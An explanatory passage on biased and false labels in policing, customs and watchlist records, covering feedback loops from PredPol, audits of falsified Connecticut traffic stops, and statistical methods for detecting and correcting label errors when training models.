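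This is good evidence that switching from the analysts to the algorithm did not cause a large, immediate change in who got arrested. It doesn't show that either method was fair, because the analysts' maps could have had the same bias. Brantingham and colleagues say that they did not test whether the arrests were biased.

The trial also could not detect a feedback loop that builds up through retraining. The two methods alternated at random in the same streets, so both used arrests and crime reports from algorithm days to make later maps. If the algorithm had slowly distorted those records, it would have affected the analysts' maps too, and the comparison might have shown no difference. A better test would assign one method to each division and follow the divisions for years.

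Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on algorithm days, although total arrests in each division stayed about the same or fell slightly. Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase to the algorithm picking places with more crime, since arrests per recorded crime were similar or lower. But patrols can also add to recorded crime, so that ratio is weaker evidence than it seems. PredPol did not train on these arrests. A department that trained an algorithm on them would see twice as many arrests where the algorithm had sent officers, and might well decide to send even more.

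Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, studied a large American police agency's regular use of PredPol. In November 2019, the agency added burglary to the crimes the software forecast, which changed the boxes officers saw. The software kept calculating the old boxes in the background, so Jabri could compare boxes that officers had been told to patrol with similar ones they never saw.

The patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 crimes per 1,000 boxes. There was weaker evidence that recorded traffic incidents went up. For a model that forecasts burglary or robbery, the loop corrects itself, because patrols reduce crime, which lowers the forecast and leads to fewer patrols. If the same agency trained a model on traffic incidents, patrols would produce more records and raise the forecast. Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on which crimes the software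 uses.

Officers can still make traffic arrests in the boxes that the forecasts flag, even when the forecasts leave out traffic offences. Jabri found that the patrols widened the gap between Black and white people in arrests for traffic incidents and for serious violence. Those arrests could later bias a different model, such as a bail score that counts past arrests.

The Markup (2021) analysed predictions that PredPol had actually made and, according to Chapman and colleagues, found that use of the software was correlated with over-policing of minority neighbourhoods. Biased records from before the software was introduced could also produce this correlation, so it doesn't prove that there is a feedback loop.

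### Current use

Motherboard reports that in a 2014 survey of American police departments, 38% said they already used predictive policing and 70% expected to adopt it within two to five years. Some forces later gave it up. Chapman and colleagues cite Los Angeles and Kent, in England, where police dropped PredPol. We can't tell from these decisions how many departments use similar tools today, possibly under other names or as part of larger systems.

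British police are adopting more AI, but Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026) say in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* that forces rarely evaluate these tools for racial disparities or publish the results. By 2025, only two police forces had published a record under the government's standard for disclosing algorithms, which they are not required to follow. Jorgensen and colleagues also say that evaluations of tools such as PredPol have not shown that the tools prevent crime, which conflicts with Jabri's result. This disagreement matters because the loop can correct itself only if patrols prevent crime.

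### Watchlist encounters

A watchlist could produce a similar loop even without a forecasting model. Officers look more closely at a listed traveller, and each encounter can add something to the file, such as a new address or the name of a companion. Suppose two brothers each fly six times a year and behave alike, but only one is on the list. After five years, his file may describe 30 encounters, while his brother has no file. An analyst who took the longer file as a sign of danger, or built a model that used the number of encounters as a feature, would be treating the consequences of the listing as evidence for it.

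In the urn model, the officer adds a ball only after finding a crime, but an encounter with a watchlisted person can be recorded even if the officer finds nothing suspicious. Encounters may also continue after the reason for the listing no longer applies, as the 2009 audit found.

Encounters can also correct a record. An officer may discover that the traveller only shares a name with a suspect, and 30 uneventful trips ought to count in someone's favour. Correction depends on whether reviewers use this information or only look for signs of a threat, which the audits did not measure. The loop is plausible for watchlists, but there is no direct evidence of how often it happens.

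To apply Ensign and colleagues' correction, an agency would need to know how likely officers were to examine each person. That chance might be close to 100% for a listed traveller and 1% for anyone else, so a suspicious find on an unlisted traveller should count about a hundred times as much as one on a listed traveller. Airports' existing random searches could provide the comparison if officers recorded every result, including searches that found nothing.

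## Detecting over-labelling

If customs officers recorded the result of every random search, the agency could estimate how often its other labels are wrong. A developer usually receives only the labels and can't tell from them how many are false.

In the earlier example of two equally risky groups, officers recorded 1,390 of the 50,000 people in the second group as positive, or 2.78%. Even if the developer knew that officers miss 20% of true positives, that recorded rate would fit two very different situations.

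| | Heavy over-labelling | No over-labelling |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 1% | 3.475% |
| False-label rate (α) | 2% | 0% |
| True positives recorded | 400 | 1,390 |
| False positives recorded | 990 | 0 |
| Label precision | 29% | 100% |

Values between the two columns fit just as well. A bigger file would let the developer measure the 2.78% more precisely, but it wouldn't help them choose a column.

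Estimating over-labelling therefore requires a further assumption or outside evidence. For example, a developer who assumes that airline crews never smuggle can use the share of crew members recorded as smugglers as an estimate of α. The estimate is too high if some crew members do smuggle, and it may not hold for passengers, because officers may be stricter or more lenient with them than with crews.

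### Using a model to find wrong labels

Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang described in 2021, assumes that a model trained on the whole file will be right about most individual records. The developer splits the file into, say, five parts and scores each part with a model trained on the other four. The developer then averages the score for each label over the records that have that label. Suppose the average smuggling score is 30% for recorded smugglers, and the average innocence score is 94% for recorded innocents. If a recorded smuggler has an innocence score of 98%, which is above the 94% average, the method marks the smuggler label as suspect.

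This works when a false label stands out from similar cases. If officers flagged nearly every student on a route, it would fail for the same reason that the filters against data poisoning fail, and it would mark the few correct labels as suspect.

Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, measured how well the method works as bias spreads through a group. They used 30,000 photographs of faces with marked outlines, and treated whether each pixel fell inside or outside an outline as its label. They shrank the outlines for some of the women and left the men's unchanged. When they altered a quarter of the women's outlines, the rate of suspected errors for women rose from 3.1% to 9.3%, and when they altered half, it reached 15%. The men's rate stayed near 3%. When they altered all of the women's outlines, the contrast between the groups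 shrank, because the model had learned the altered outlines as normal.

Parikh and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation, but they think moderate bias is the most common case. That may be true of medical images, but nobody knows whether it is true of agency records, where a policy or a shared fear can affect every officer at once.

Their other results suggest more caution. Enlarging the outlines, the closest equivalent of over-labelling, gave a weaker signal of the error's direction than shrinking them did. In a set of cell images where the bias affected only about 4% of pixels, the suspected error rate hardly changed. In a set of skin photographs, the method flagged twice as many suspected errors for darker skin as for lighter skin before the researchers had altered anything. The original outlines may have been worse for darker skin, or those images may just have been harder for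 the model.

Ordinary testing, which used the altered labels, was even more misleading. As the share of altered outlines rose from half to three-quarters, the accuracy gap between men and women appeared to narrow from 11.4 to 10 percentage points, although it had grown from 5.5 to 17 points when measured against the original outlines.

Another approach uses influence functions, which estimate how the model's error on one test case would change if a particular training record counted slightly more. For test case k and training record j, the estimate is

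influence = −g_k H⁻¹ g_j,

where g_k and g_j measure how the error on each case responds to small changes in the model's weights, and H measures how those responses themselves change. A record that increases the error on many of the cases the model gets wrong may have a false label.

In *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) tried this on handwritten fours and nines after relabelling a random fifth of the nines as fours. At one cut-off, the method caught almost 90% of the false labels and wrongly flagged 0.4% of the correct ones. It did much worse on chest X-rays, where they had changed a fifth of the positive diagnoses of fluid around the lungs to negative. Of the ten training images that most increased the error on one misclassified X-ray, only three had altered labels.

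The digits were an easy test. Four-fifths of the nines still had the right label, and the researchers altered only the training data, so they knew when the model had made a mistake. In an agency's file, officers also labelled the test cases. When the model disagrees with one of those labels, the label may be wrong, and the method would then flag correct records as suspect.

A developer can also compare whole groups. Ceccon and colleagues train a model on the file and check how well its scores separate recorded positives from recorded negatives in each group. They treat worse separation in the disadvantaged group as a sign of label bias. Their measure of this difference rose on nearly all their datasets as they flipped more of that group's labels, but it barely changed on the COMPAS data about reoffending. They concede that it may be impossible to tell biased labels from accurate ones that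 reflect real differences between groups, the same problem as choosing between the two columns of the table.

### When two agencies agree

A second agency's labels for the same people provide information that a single file lacks. In 1979, Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate the error rates of several labellers without knowing the correct labels. Their method starts with a rough guess for each case, such as the majority's answer, and estimates how often each labeller disagrees with these guesses. It then revises the guesses, giving more weight to labellers who seem accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

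Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two labellers can be enough. Two agencies can both flag a person, both clear the person, or disagree in either direction. The shares of these four outcomes must add up to 100%, so a single population provides three independent facts. But there are five unknowns, which are the base rate and each agency's α and β. A second population with a different base rate adds three more facts and only one more unknown, its base rate, making six of each.

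The count works only if each agency has the same error rates in both populations, which label bias rules out. The agencies must also make their errors independently. Suppose two agencies each assess 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are true positives and 99,000 are innocent. Each agency has an α of 2% and a β of 20%.

| | Independent errors | One agency copies the other |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent people both flag | 40 | 1,980 |
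| True positives both flag | 640 | 800 |
| Precision among people both flag | 94% | 29% |

If the agencies' errors are independent, agreement between them is strong evidence that they are right. If one copies the other, they never disagree, and Hui and Walter's method would estimate both error rates as zero. Even if the second agency accepts only one in ten of the first agency's false entries without checking and otherwise works independently, the number of innocent people flagged by both rises from 40 to about 234.

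The antivirus company Kaspersky tested whether its competitors copied verdicts. According to WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and Unacceptable Shortcuts* (2010), it created 20 harmless files and set its own software to report ten of them as malicious. It then uploaded the files to VirusTotal, a service that runs many companies' scanners on the same file. Ten days later, up to 14 other companies were also reporting files from those ten as malicious. According to a later report in Lincoln Daily News, antivirus companies licensed each other's detection engines and exchanged samples, so they had many opportunities to copy one another's verdicts.

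Kaspersky wanted to show that others were exploiting its work, and WeLiveSecurity belongs to a rival, ESET, which said it was not among the 14. WeLiveSecurity also pointed out that several of the companies had flagged only one or two of the files, and that at least one had called them merely "suspicious". Even so, the experiment shows that a researcher who counted how many scanners flagged a file could have mistaken one company's false label for a consensus, though it doesn't show how common copying was.

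An auditor could test government databases in the same way, by adding a fictitious person to one and checking which others copy the name. This would be risky if a real traveller had the same name. A safer check is to look for shared mistakes, such as the same misspelling or wrong birth date in two files. Neither check would detect errors that two agencies share only because they work under the same pressure.

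### Traces of an incentive

When a reward or penalty changes sharply at a threshold, people who write records have a reason to put cases on one side of it. Records then pile up on that side, which economists call bunching.

In Florida, the fine for driving 10 miles per hour over the limit is about $75 higher than for driving 9 over. Officers usually know a driver's speed from radar, but they choose what to write on the ticket. Goncalves and Mello (2018), in *A Few Bad Apples?*, examined Florida Highway Patrol tickets from 2005 to 2015 and found many at 9 over and very few at 8 or 10. A third of the officers had no such cluster at 9, so drivers staying just below the threshold can't explain it.

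We can estimate how many speeds lenient officers changed by comparing their tickets with those of strict officers. The two groups seemed to stop similar drivers at the same place and time, so the strict officers' tickets give a good idea of the real speeds. Suppose strict officers write 1% of their tickets at 9 over the limit and lenient officers write 46% at that speed on the same roads. Then about 45 in every 100 of the lenient officers' tickets state a false speed, although we can't tell which ones.

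Lenient officers reduced the speed written on the ticket more often for white drivers than for minority drivers, by six percentage points on a base of 45%. Goncalves and Mello estimate that, within a given location, minority drivers' higher speeds explained only 17% of this gap. In the published version, Goncalves and Mello (2021) estimate that 42% of officers discriminated. In the draft, they also found that an officer's first 100 tickets gave an early indication of whether that officer discriminated.

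These errors are the opposite of over-labelling. For a model that predicts who drives at least 10 over the limit, they raise the miss rate more for white drivers. Minority drivers would seem more dangerous by comparison even if all their tickets were accurate.

Crack cocaine cases may contain errors in the other direction. In 2010, a new law raised the threshold for a ten-year mandatory minimum sentence in US federal courts from 50 to 280 grams. Tuttle (2025), in *Racial Disparities in Federal Sentencing*, found a sharp rise after 2010 in cases sentenced at 280 grams, especially for Black and Hispanic offenders. The statistics blog StatsChat (2020) quotes Tuttle's finding that police drug seizure data showed no matching increase at 280 grams, which makes it less likely that the rise came from dealers choosing to carry that amount because it is about ten ounces.

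A cluster of cases at 280 grams could still have two causes. A prosecutor may have counted 200 grams as 280, which creates a false positive for the label "enough to require ten years". Or a plea bargain may have reduced 400 grams to 280, which makes the amount wrong but leaves that label unchanged. A shortage of cases just below 280 would suggest that someone raised the amounts, and a shortage above it would suggest that someone lowered them.

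Bunching can also occur over time. If officers have a monthly arrest target, an analyst should find extra arrests at the end of each month. Goncalves and Mello looked for similar peaks in Florida's speeding tickets and found none, which fits their understanding that the patrol had no quota. But a customs officer who fears blame has the same reason to over-label every day and for every traveller. There is no threshold in that case, so an analyst looking for bunching would find none.

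### Invented traffic stops in Connecticut

In 2018, an internal investigation found that four Connecticut state troopers had falsified traffic stop records. According to CT Mirror, they had made up hundreds of tickets to get better assignments, pay rises, promotions and special vehicles. After journalists reported the case, researchers who monitor racial profiling for the state looked for more false records. They compared over 800,000 infractions that troopers had entered in the profiling database between 2014 and 2021 with the records of the court system, which handles the actual tickets. Because an invented ticket has no driver to send to court, it should appear only in the profiling database.

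The researchers could not match 25,966 entries, and thought the number of false entries might exceed 58,000. The unmatched entries were more likely to describe white drivers. Tickets in the court system but missing from the profiling database were more likely to involve Black or Hispanic drivers. Both kinds of error made the police appear to stop fewer minority drivers than they did. The audit identified 130 officers with the largest discrepancies.

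Connecticut's governor then appointed a former federal prosecutor, Deirdre Daly, to find out whether the officers had done this on purpose. In early 2024, Daly's team concluded that 74 of the 81 officers still in service had probably not falsified anything intentionally, but that the other seven might have. The team found no evidence that anyone had tried to skew the racial data, and blamed carelessness, dispatchers' mistakes and faulty equipment. Some officers had entered racial data for a stop when they had only issued a parking ticket, as CT Examiner's *Report Largely Clears State Police of Falsifying Traffic Stop Data* (2024) reports.

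The police union called this a vindication. Ken Barone, who led the audit, told Connecticut Public (2024) that it confirmed his findings, because the audit had said only that the records were likely to be "false or inaccurate". Comparing databases was a good way to find bad records but a poor way to find dishonest officers. Treating every officer on the audit's list as a liar would have been over-labelling, since fewer than one in ten of the active officers on it may have lied.

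Daly's result also has weaknesses. Her team relied on the state police's own effort to reconcile the records, and it did not examine whether officers had deliberately left stops out. Retired officers did not have to cooperate, and the team could not reach a conclusion about 14 of the 49 on the list. Barone told CT Examiner that the 20 or 25 people with the most significant discrepancies had all retired. Federal investigators closed their criminal inquiry in 2024, although seven officers still faced possible discipline, according to Governing's *Feds Close Investigation into Connecticut’s Fake Traffic Tickets*.

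The officers' motives matter less to someone training a model on these stops than they did to the governor, because a parking ticket entered as a traffic stop is as false a label as an invented stop. Motives still matter for preventing false labels, since a better computer terminal might prevent the parking ticket error but would not stop a trooper from inventing stops to get a promotion.

### What searches find

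An officer who searches a suitcase learns whether the suspicion was justified. The share of searches that find contraband is called the hit rate. Economists have long compared hit rates between groups to test for bias, an approach that Goncalves and Mello trace to Gary Becker's work in 1957. If officers care only about finding contraband but have a lower hit rate for one group, they may be searching that group on weaker grounds.

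The objection to comparing hit rates is that they are averages, which may not reflect the officers' cut-off for searching someone. Suppose officers search everyone with at least a 10% chance of carrying contraband, whatever their group. In the first group, they search 100 people with a 12% chance and 100 with an 80% chance. In the second, they search 100 people with a 12% chance and 100 with a 30% chance. The hit rates are 46% and 21%, although the officers applied the same standard to both groups. Officers with unequal standards can also have equal hit rates. If half the people they search in the first group have a 12% chance and half have a 20% chance, while in the second group half have a 6% chance and half have a 26% chance, both hit rates are 16%.

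Knowles, Persico and Todd, who applied the test to traffic searches in 2001, addressed this problem with a model in which people whom police search more often respond by carrying contraband less often, until everyone in a group is equally likely to carry it. The average chance of finding contraband then equals the chance at the cut-off. This requires people to know what makes officers suspicious and to adjust to it, which seems unlikely for most travellers at an airport.

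The objection matters less to someone choosing training labels. If officers search everyone they flag and record the results honestly, the hit rate is the precision of their flags as labels. In the first example, 46% of the flags in one group and 21% in the other are correct, so a model should not treat the two groups' flags as equally good evidence, whether or not the officers were biased. The hit rate contains no information about smugglers the officers never searched.

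To find out whether officers should flag fewer people, we need the hit rate among the people they only just decided to flag. We can estimate it if travellers meet officers at random, for instance because they join whichever queue is shortest. Suppose one officer flags 100 of 1,000 travellers and finds 30 smugglers, while a colleague flags 200 of 1,000 similar travellers and finds 33. The colleague flagged 100 more people but found only three more smugglers, so the hit rate among those extra people is 3%, compared with 16.5% for everyone the colleague flagged. This estimate assumes that both officers search equally well and that the colleague would also have flagged everyone the first officer did.

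When tips are assigned to examiners by chance, comparing the examiners can reveal errors even if nobody learns which tips were real threats. Suppose the FBI gives each incoming tip to whichever examiner is free, and one examiner passes on 5% while another passes on 20%. Out of every 100 similar tips, at least 15 must be either real threats that the first examiner would close or harmless tips that the second would pass on. If only 1% of tips concern a real threat, at least 14 of those 15 are harmless tips that the second examiner would pass on.

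### Checking a random sample

The most direct way to measure over-labelling is with a trusted sample. An outsider draws 400 of the second group's recorded positives at random and determines whether each label is correct. If 29% are correct, the margin of error is a little over four percentage points, so the label precision of the whole file is probably between 25% and 33%. The margin would be about the same for a file of a million positives. Halving the margin would take a sample of 1,600.

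The sample also gives a good estimate of α. If 71% of 1,390 positives are false, officers wrongly recorded about 987 people. Nearly all of the 50,000 people are innocent, whatever the exact base rate, so α must be about 987/50,000, or 2%.

Missed cases are far harder to measure than false positives. In this group, 100 true positives are among the 48,610 people whom officers recorded as negative. A random sample of 400 negatives has a 44% chance of containing none of them. The outsider would have to check nearly 10,000 people to find 20. An agency may therefore never learn how many true cases it missed, even though it can find out with little checking how many of its positives are false.

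If the outsider auditing the labels knows what the officers wrote, he or she may side with them in doubtful cases. Mixing flagged and unflagged suitcases and hiding the labels helps prevent this. An audit may also leave some cases unresolved. If 100 of the 400 prove correct, 240 prove false and 60 can't be settled, precision could be anywhere from 25% to 40%. On a watchlist, nearly every case might stay unresolved.

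A survey can replace an audit if it measures the base rate independently of the agency. Suppose a reliable anonymous survey finds that 1% of the second group are true positives. The recorded rate of 2.78% then implies a false-label rate, α, of 1.8% if officers miss no true positives and 2.8% if they miss them all. Because true positives are rare, the survey limits α to this narrow range even when the miss rate is unknown.

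But people don't always admit to crimes. If the true rate were 2% and half of the offenders lied, the survey would still find 1%. With a miss rate of 20%, the real α would be 1.2%, but a researcher who trusted the survey would estimate 2%. Surveys are more useful for comparing groups, provided that people in each are about equally honest. Fogliato and colleagues note, citing such surveys, that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, but that Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. Terrorism watchlists can't be checked this way, because nobody can run a comparable survey of would-be terrorists.

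### How wrong the labels would have to be

When an audit is impossible, a researcher can use sensitivity analysis to work out how many labels would have to be wrong to overturn a conclusion, and then judge whether that many errors are plausible. Fogliato and colleagues used it to test how the evaluation of COMPAS would change if some white defendants had reoffended without being caught. They worked out which scores these hidden reoffenders would need to have to change the result the most in each direction.

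Defenders of COMPAS had argued that it treated both races alike because Black and white defendants with the same score were re-arrested at similar rates. If 4% of white defendants were hidden reoffenders, this similarity might not hold for actual reoffending, depending on the hidden reoffenders' scores. At 7%, it would not hold whatever their scores. In another version of the test, 20 hidden reoffenders would be enough to remove the similarity if they all scored 8 out of 10.

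In Pennsylvania, reoffenders who were never arrested could explain an apparent fault. Fogliato and colleagues built a score from the state's sentencing data that had the same problem with white offenders as the commission's own tool. The problem would disappear if 1,001 white reoffenders (6.9% of all white reoffenders) had escaped arrest. The calculation again assumes that every Black reoffender was arrested, so the 6.9% represents a difference between the groups in the share who escaped arrest. A difference of that size is easy to believe, given how few offences lead to an arrest.

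Making so few assumptions can leave the answers very vague. COMPAS ranked a white defendant who was re-arrested above one who was not about 69% of the time. If 12% of white defendants were hidden reoffenders, the corresponding figure for actual reoffending could be anywhere from 51%, which is close to chance, to 84%.

We can ask the same question about over-labelling. With recorded rates of 1.3% and 2.8%, a developer might conclude that the second group in the earlier example is riskier than the first. Suppose officers miss the same share of true positives in both groups and never wrongly flag anyone in the first. The conclusion then fails if at least 742 of the second group's 1,390 positives are false. A false-label rate of only about 1.5% would produce that many, even though they make up 53% of the group's positives. An audit therefore has to establish whether the second group's label precision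 is above 47%. A sample of 400 positives would put it near 29%, so the developer would have to abandon the conclusion. The developer would also have to audit the first group to discover that the two are equally risky.

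## Correcting the labels during training

Suppose an audit of the two-group file finds that officers wrongly flag 0.5% of the innocent people in the first group and 2% in the second, and miss 20% of the true positives in both. The developer can then solve the recorded-rate formula for the true rate:

true rate = (recorded rate − α) / (1 − α − β).

For the second group this gives (2.78% − 2%) / 0.78, or 1%. The same calculation also gives 1% for the first group, whose recorded rate is just under 1.3%. This correction deals directly with the false labels, unlike deleting a feature or discounting what patrols find.

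### A small mistake in α

The answer for the second group is only as good as the estimates of α and β.

| Assumed α | Assumed β | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 20% | 1.63% |
| 2% | 20% | 1% |
| 2.5% | 20% | 0.36% |
| 3% | 20% | Below zero |
| 2% | 0% | 0.80% |
| 2% | 40% | 1.34% |

An error of half a percentage point in α distorts the estimate more here than an error of 20 points in β. True positives are rare, so most of the recorded rate consists of false positives, and the formula subtracts α from a recorded rate that is only slightly larger. If 30% of the group were truly positive, the same errors in α would give estimates of 30.4% and 29.5%.

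One way to estimate α is from people known to be negative, such as the airline crews in the earlier example. If officers have recorded 20 of 1,000 such people as positive, the estimate is 2%, with a margin of error of almost a percentage point. The true share of positives in the population could then be anywhere from zero to about 2.1%. Reducing the margin to half a point would take about 3,000 known negatives. Auditing 400 of the recorded positives instead would narrow the range for the true share to between about 0.9% and 1.1%, if β is 20%.

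The formula is also accurate only if α is right for each kind of person. Suppose a tenth of the second group are students, and officers wrongly flag 10% of innocent students but only 1.1% of everyone else. The average is still about 2%. If the true rate is 1% for both students and non-students, a developer who uses the average will estimate 11% for students and slightly less than zero for the rest. The negative estimate is a sign that something is wrong, but the developer could easily believe the 11%.

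### Correcting the loss function

A developer can also make the correction during training, by changing the loss function that the program tries to minimise. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, give a general recipe. Let L₁ be the loss on a case if it is truly positive and L₀ the loss if it is truly negative. The program replaces them with

- [(1 − α)L₁ − βL₀] / (1 − α − β) for a recorded positive, and
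- [(1 − β)L₀ − αL₁] / (1 − α − β) for a recorded negative.

In the customs file, α is 5% and β is 20%. Suppose the loss is 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right one, and a model classifies every traveller as innocent. The corrected loss is 1.27 for each traveller whom officers recorded as a smuggler and −0.07 for each traveller they did not. Among 100 innocent travellers, officers flag five, who add 6.3 to the total, and the other 95 subtract 6.3. The total is zero, which is correct because the model was right about all of them. Among 100 smugglers, the total is 100, because the model was wrong about all of them. The correction does not identify which labels are false, but on average it gives the same loss as true labels would.

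Dividing by 1 − α − β magnifies chance variation in the data, especially when α and β are large. If both are 40%, the program divides by 0.2. Natarajan and colleagues tested the method by flipping labels in six standard datasets. On a heart disease dataset, the method was 84% accurate when they flipped 30% of the positives and 10% of the negatives. When they flipped 40% of each, accuracy fell to 57%, barely above the 56% that a model would get by giving everyone the more common answer.

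Their theory assumes that the developer knows α and β, but in the experiments they tried several values and kept those that worked best on held-out records, whose labels they had also corrupted. Doing this with an agency's file is risky, because the values that best reproduce the officers' labels will tend to correct them least. They also found that accuracy usually changed little when they used the wrong error rates. This is consistent with the table above, because a yes-or-no answer about a fairly common condition can stay the same even when the estimated probability changes a lot.

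Accuracy is a poor measure of performance when positives are rare. *Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2018) extends the approach to other measures. This follow-up still assumes that the chance of a false label depends only on the true state. The original paper left labels chosen by an adversary to future work.

### Reweighting the records

*Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (Jiang and Nachum, 2019) offers a method that doesn't need α or β. It assumes instead that the true labels satisfy some standard of fairness, such as the same true rate in every group, and that the labeller is biased but otherwise trying to be accurate. Mathematically, the second assumption means that the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as a given amount of bias allows. Closeness is defined by KL-divergence, a standard measure of how far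 apart two sets of probabilities are.

From these assumptions, Jiang and Nachum prove that bias multiplies everyone's odds of a positive label by a factor that depends only on their group, at least when the standard is equal rates. A developer can undo this by giving some records more weight in training than others:

1. Train a model with equal weights.
2. Compare how often it predicts a positive in each group.
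3. If it does so too often in one group, reduce the weight of that group's recorded positives and increase the weight of its recorded negatives.
4. Retrain, and repeat until the rates match.

The labels themselves stay unchanged, which Jiang and Nachum consider a legal advantage because a court might regard changed labels as falsified data.

An officer with an arrest target may not be trying to be accurate. Suppose 90% of people in each of two groups have a true rate of zero and 10% have a true rate of 10%, and the features show which people have which rate. Officers flag innocent people at random, 0.5% of them in the first group and 2% in the second. The developer reweights the second group until its average score matches the first group's.

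| | True rate | First group's score | Second group before reweighting | Second group after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk people | 0% | 0.5% | 2% | 0.9% |
| High-risk people | 10% | 8.5% | 9.8% | 4.7% |
| Average | 1% | 1.3% | 2.8% | 1.3% |

The two groups now have the same average score, but low-risk people in the second group still score almost twice as high as their counterparts in the first, and high-risk people score little more than half as high. These differences remain because the false labels added about the same amount to everyone's score, while reweighting can only multiply the odds. The method still equalises the groups' averages, which an agency may want as a matter of policy, but there is no longer any reason to think that it recovers the true labels. When officers over-label both groups equally, the method also has no gap between the groups to correct.

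If the true rates do differ, the method will remove a real difference. The recorded labels can't reveal whether this has happened.

One of Jiang and Nachum's experiments closely resembles over-labelling. They relabelled a random fifth of the training images in a set of handwritten digits as the number 2. A model trained on these labels was 88.2% accurate on correctly labelled test images. Reweighting raised this to 96.2%, close to the 97.9% of a model trained on the original labels. But they gave the method the true share of 2s, which was 10%, and finding the true share of smugglers that precisely would be much of an agency's problem.

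On the COMPAS reoffending data, reweighting reduced the gap between groups in the rate of positive predictions from about 0.20 to 0.02, and the error rate rose from 31% to 35%. The error rate counts disagreements with re-arrest records, so the rise doesn't show that the predictions of reoffending got worse.

### Deleting suspect labels

Confident learning looks for records whose labels disagree with a model's scores. Developers can also use it to correct the training data by deleting those records. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2023) point out in *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning* that a single model may mostly learn the patterns of the largest group and misjudge everyone else's labels. Their version trains a separate model for each group. It deletes a recorded positive if its score is below the average for that group's recorded negatives, and a recorded negative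 if its score is above the average for that group's recorded positives.

A test on 10,000 artificial cases compared ordinary confident learning with a version that uses a separate model for each group. In the smaller group, 40% of true positives were labelled negative and 5% of true negatives were labelled positive. In the larger group, 5% of true positives and 20% of true negatives had the wrong label. The separate models found more of the false labels and deleted fewer correct ones. In the smaller group, ordinary confident learning left a larger share of true positives mislabelled than deleting records at random would have.

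They also used real posts about young adults and seniors, labeled with a single question about whether each post was hate speech. The reference labels came from a more careful survey that covered eight aspects of each post. The separate models again found more of the wrong labels than ordinary confident learning did, and about the same share of their deletions were correct.

This method may work poorly when positives are rare. In the second group of the example above, the average score is 2.7% for recorded negatives and 4.7% for recorded positives. Low-risk people score 2%, so the method correctly deletes all 900 false positives among them. But high-risk people score 9.8%, so it also deletes all 4,510 high-risk people whom officers had recorded as negative, 4,410 of whom are innocent. Every high-risk person left in the file has a positive label, so a model retrained on it would give high-risk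 people a score near 100%, although their true rate is 10%.

Deleting only the suspect positives would work much better here, with scores of 0% and 9.8%. That is partly because nobody in the low-risk category is a true positive. If a few were, the method would delete their labels along with the false ones.

### Buying more labels

Developers who worry about a model's performance on some group often try to collect more data about that group. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) tested what happens when the new labels have the same bias as the old ones.

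Their first experiment used American census records that show whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. About a third of the men did, compared with a tenth of the women. Income is a poor proxy for someone's skills or contribution, so the researchers simulated a fairer label by changing the labels of randomly chosen women from negative to positive until the two rates matched. They then trained a model on the original labels, starting with ten people and adding one at a time up to a limit of 200. Five algorithms chose whose label to add next, and three of them were designed to reduce unfairness.

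With one of these algorithms, men appeared to be disadvantaged, and the accuracy gap between men and women appeared to shrink as the labels came in. But measured against the simulated true labels, women were disadvantaged and the gap was growing. The other algorithms showed a similar pattern.

The second experiment used 1,471 tweets, each labelled as offensive or not by about ten of 170 people. For each tweet, the researchers kept only the label from the person most biased against African American English. They compared the results with labels from a different group, who had been told to consider the context. Again, as the researchers bought more labels, the gap between dialects shrank when measured against the biased labels but grew when measured against the better ones, so the algorithm that looked the fairest of the five may have been the least fair.

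Both experiments are close to worst cases, one because the true labels were simulated and the other because the researchers deliberately picked the most biased labeller. Li and colleagues also concede that their better labels for the tweets may contain some bias. But an agency's file often resembles the second experiment, since many records have only one labeller. A developer who asked the customs agency for more records on the group the model seemed to serve worst could easily choose the wrong group.

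### Using a small trusted sample

Robust learning algorithms are designed for data that someone has corrupted. Charikar and colleagues explain that they can work because bad records either resemble good ones, and so can change the answer only a little, or look very different and form a separate cluster that the algorithm can set aside. Once bad records are the majority, the algorithm can't identify which cluster to keep, but it can still produce the short list of candidate answers mentioned earlier.

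Suppose five border posts each supply a fifth of the customs file, and only one labels carefully. A list of perhaps five models might include one close to what the careful post's records would have produced alone. An outsider then chooses between the models by checking a few cases, ideally ones on which they disagree. If one model gives students on a certain route a 30% chance of smuggling and another gives them 1%, searching 50 such students should turn up about 15 smugglers or almost none, depending on which model is right.

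Charikar and colleagues call this semi-verified learning. The number of verified cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate answers, so a much longer list requires only a few more cases. The candidates get less accurate as the share of good data falls. For estimating an average, the upper bound on the error roughly doubles when that share drops from 40% to 10%. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier algorithms produced only low-accuracy lists, so the final answers were inaccurate even when verified data was used to choose from the list.

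*Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021), which deals more directly with labels, proves that a program can learn a simple cut-off rule even if most of the labellers are adversarial, as long as the others make only a limited number of random mistakes. Neither result helps when one agency writes every label and follows the same policy everywhere. All five posts would then supply the same false labels, and the list might not contain a good answer. The developer could still use the trusted sample to discover that every candidate was wrong, but would need far more verified cases to train a replacement.

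How easily anyone could get a trusted sample depends on the offence:

- *Fraud* is the easiest. A welfare office can draw applications at random and let an outside auditor compare them with bank statements and other records. Most cases have an answer, although an auditor may find it hard to tell fraud from an honest mistake. The checks also have a cost, because they subject people to an investigation without any reason to suspect them.
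- *Arrests* are harder. A reviewer can watch body-camera video or have a laboratory test the drugs, which may show whether police arrested the right person. There is no comparable way to check people whom police never arrested.
- *Terrorism* is the hardest. Even a thorough investigation may not settle what someone intends to do. If one person in 100,000 were a terrorist, an outsider would have to check about 300,000 random people to have a 95% chance of including even one. The evidence is often secret too, and officials with access to it usually work for the agencies that wrote the labels.

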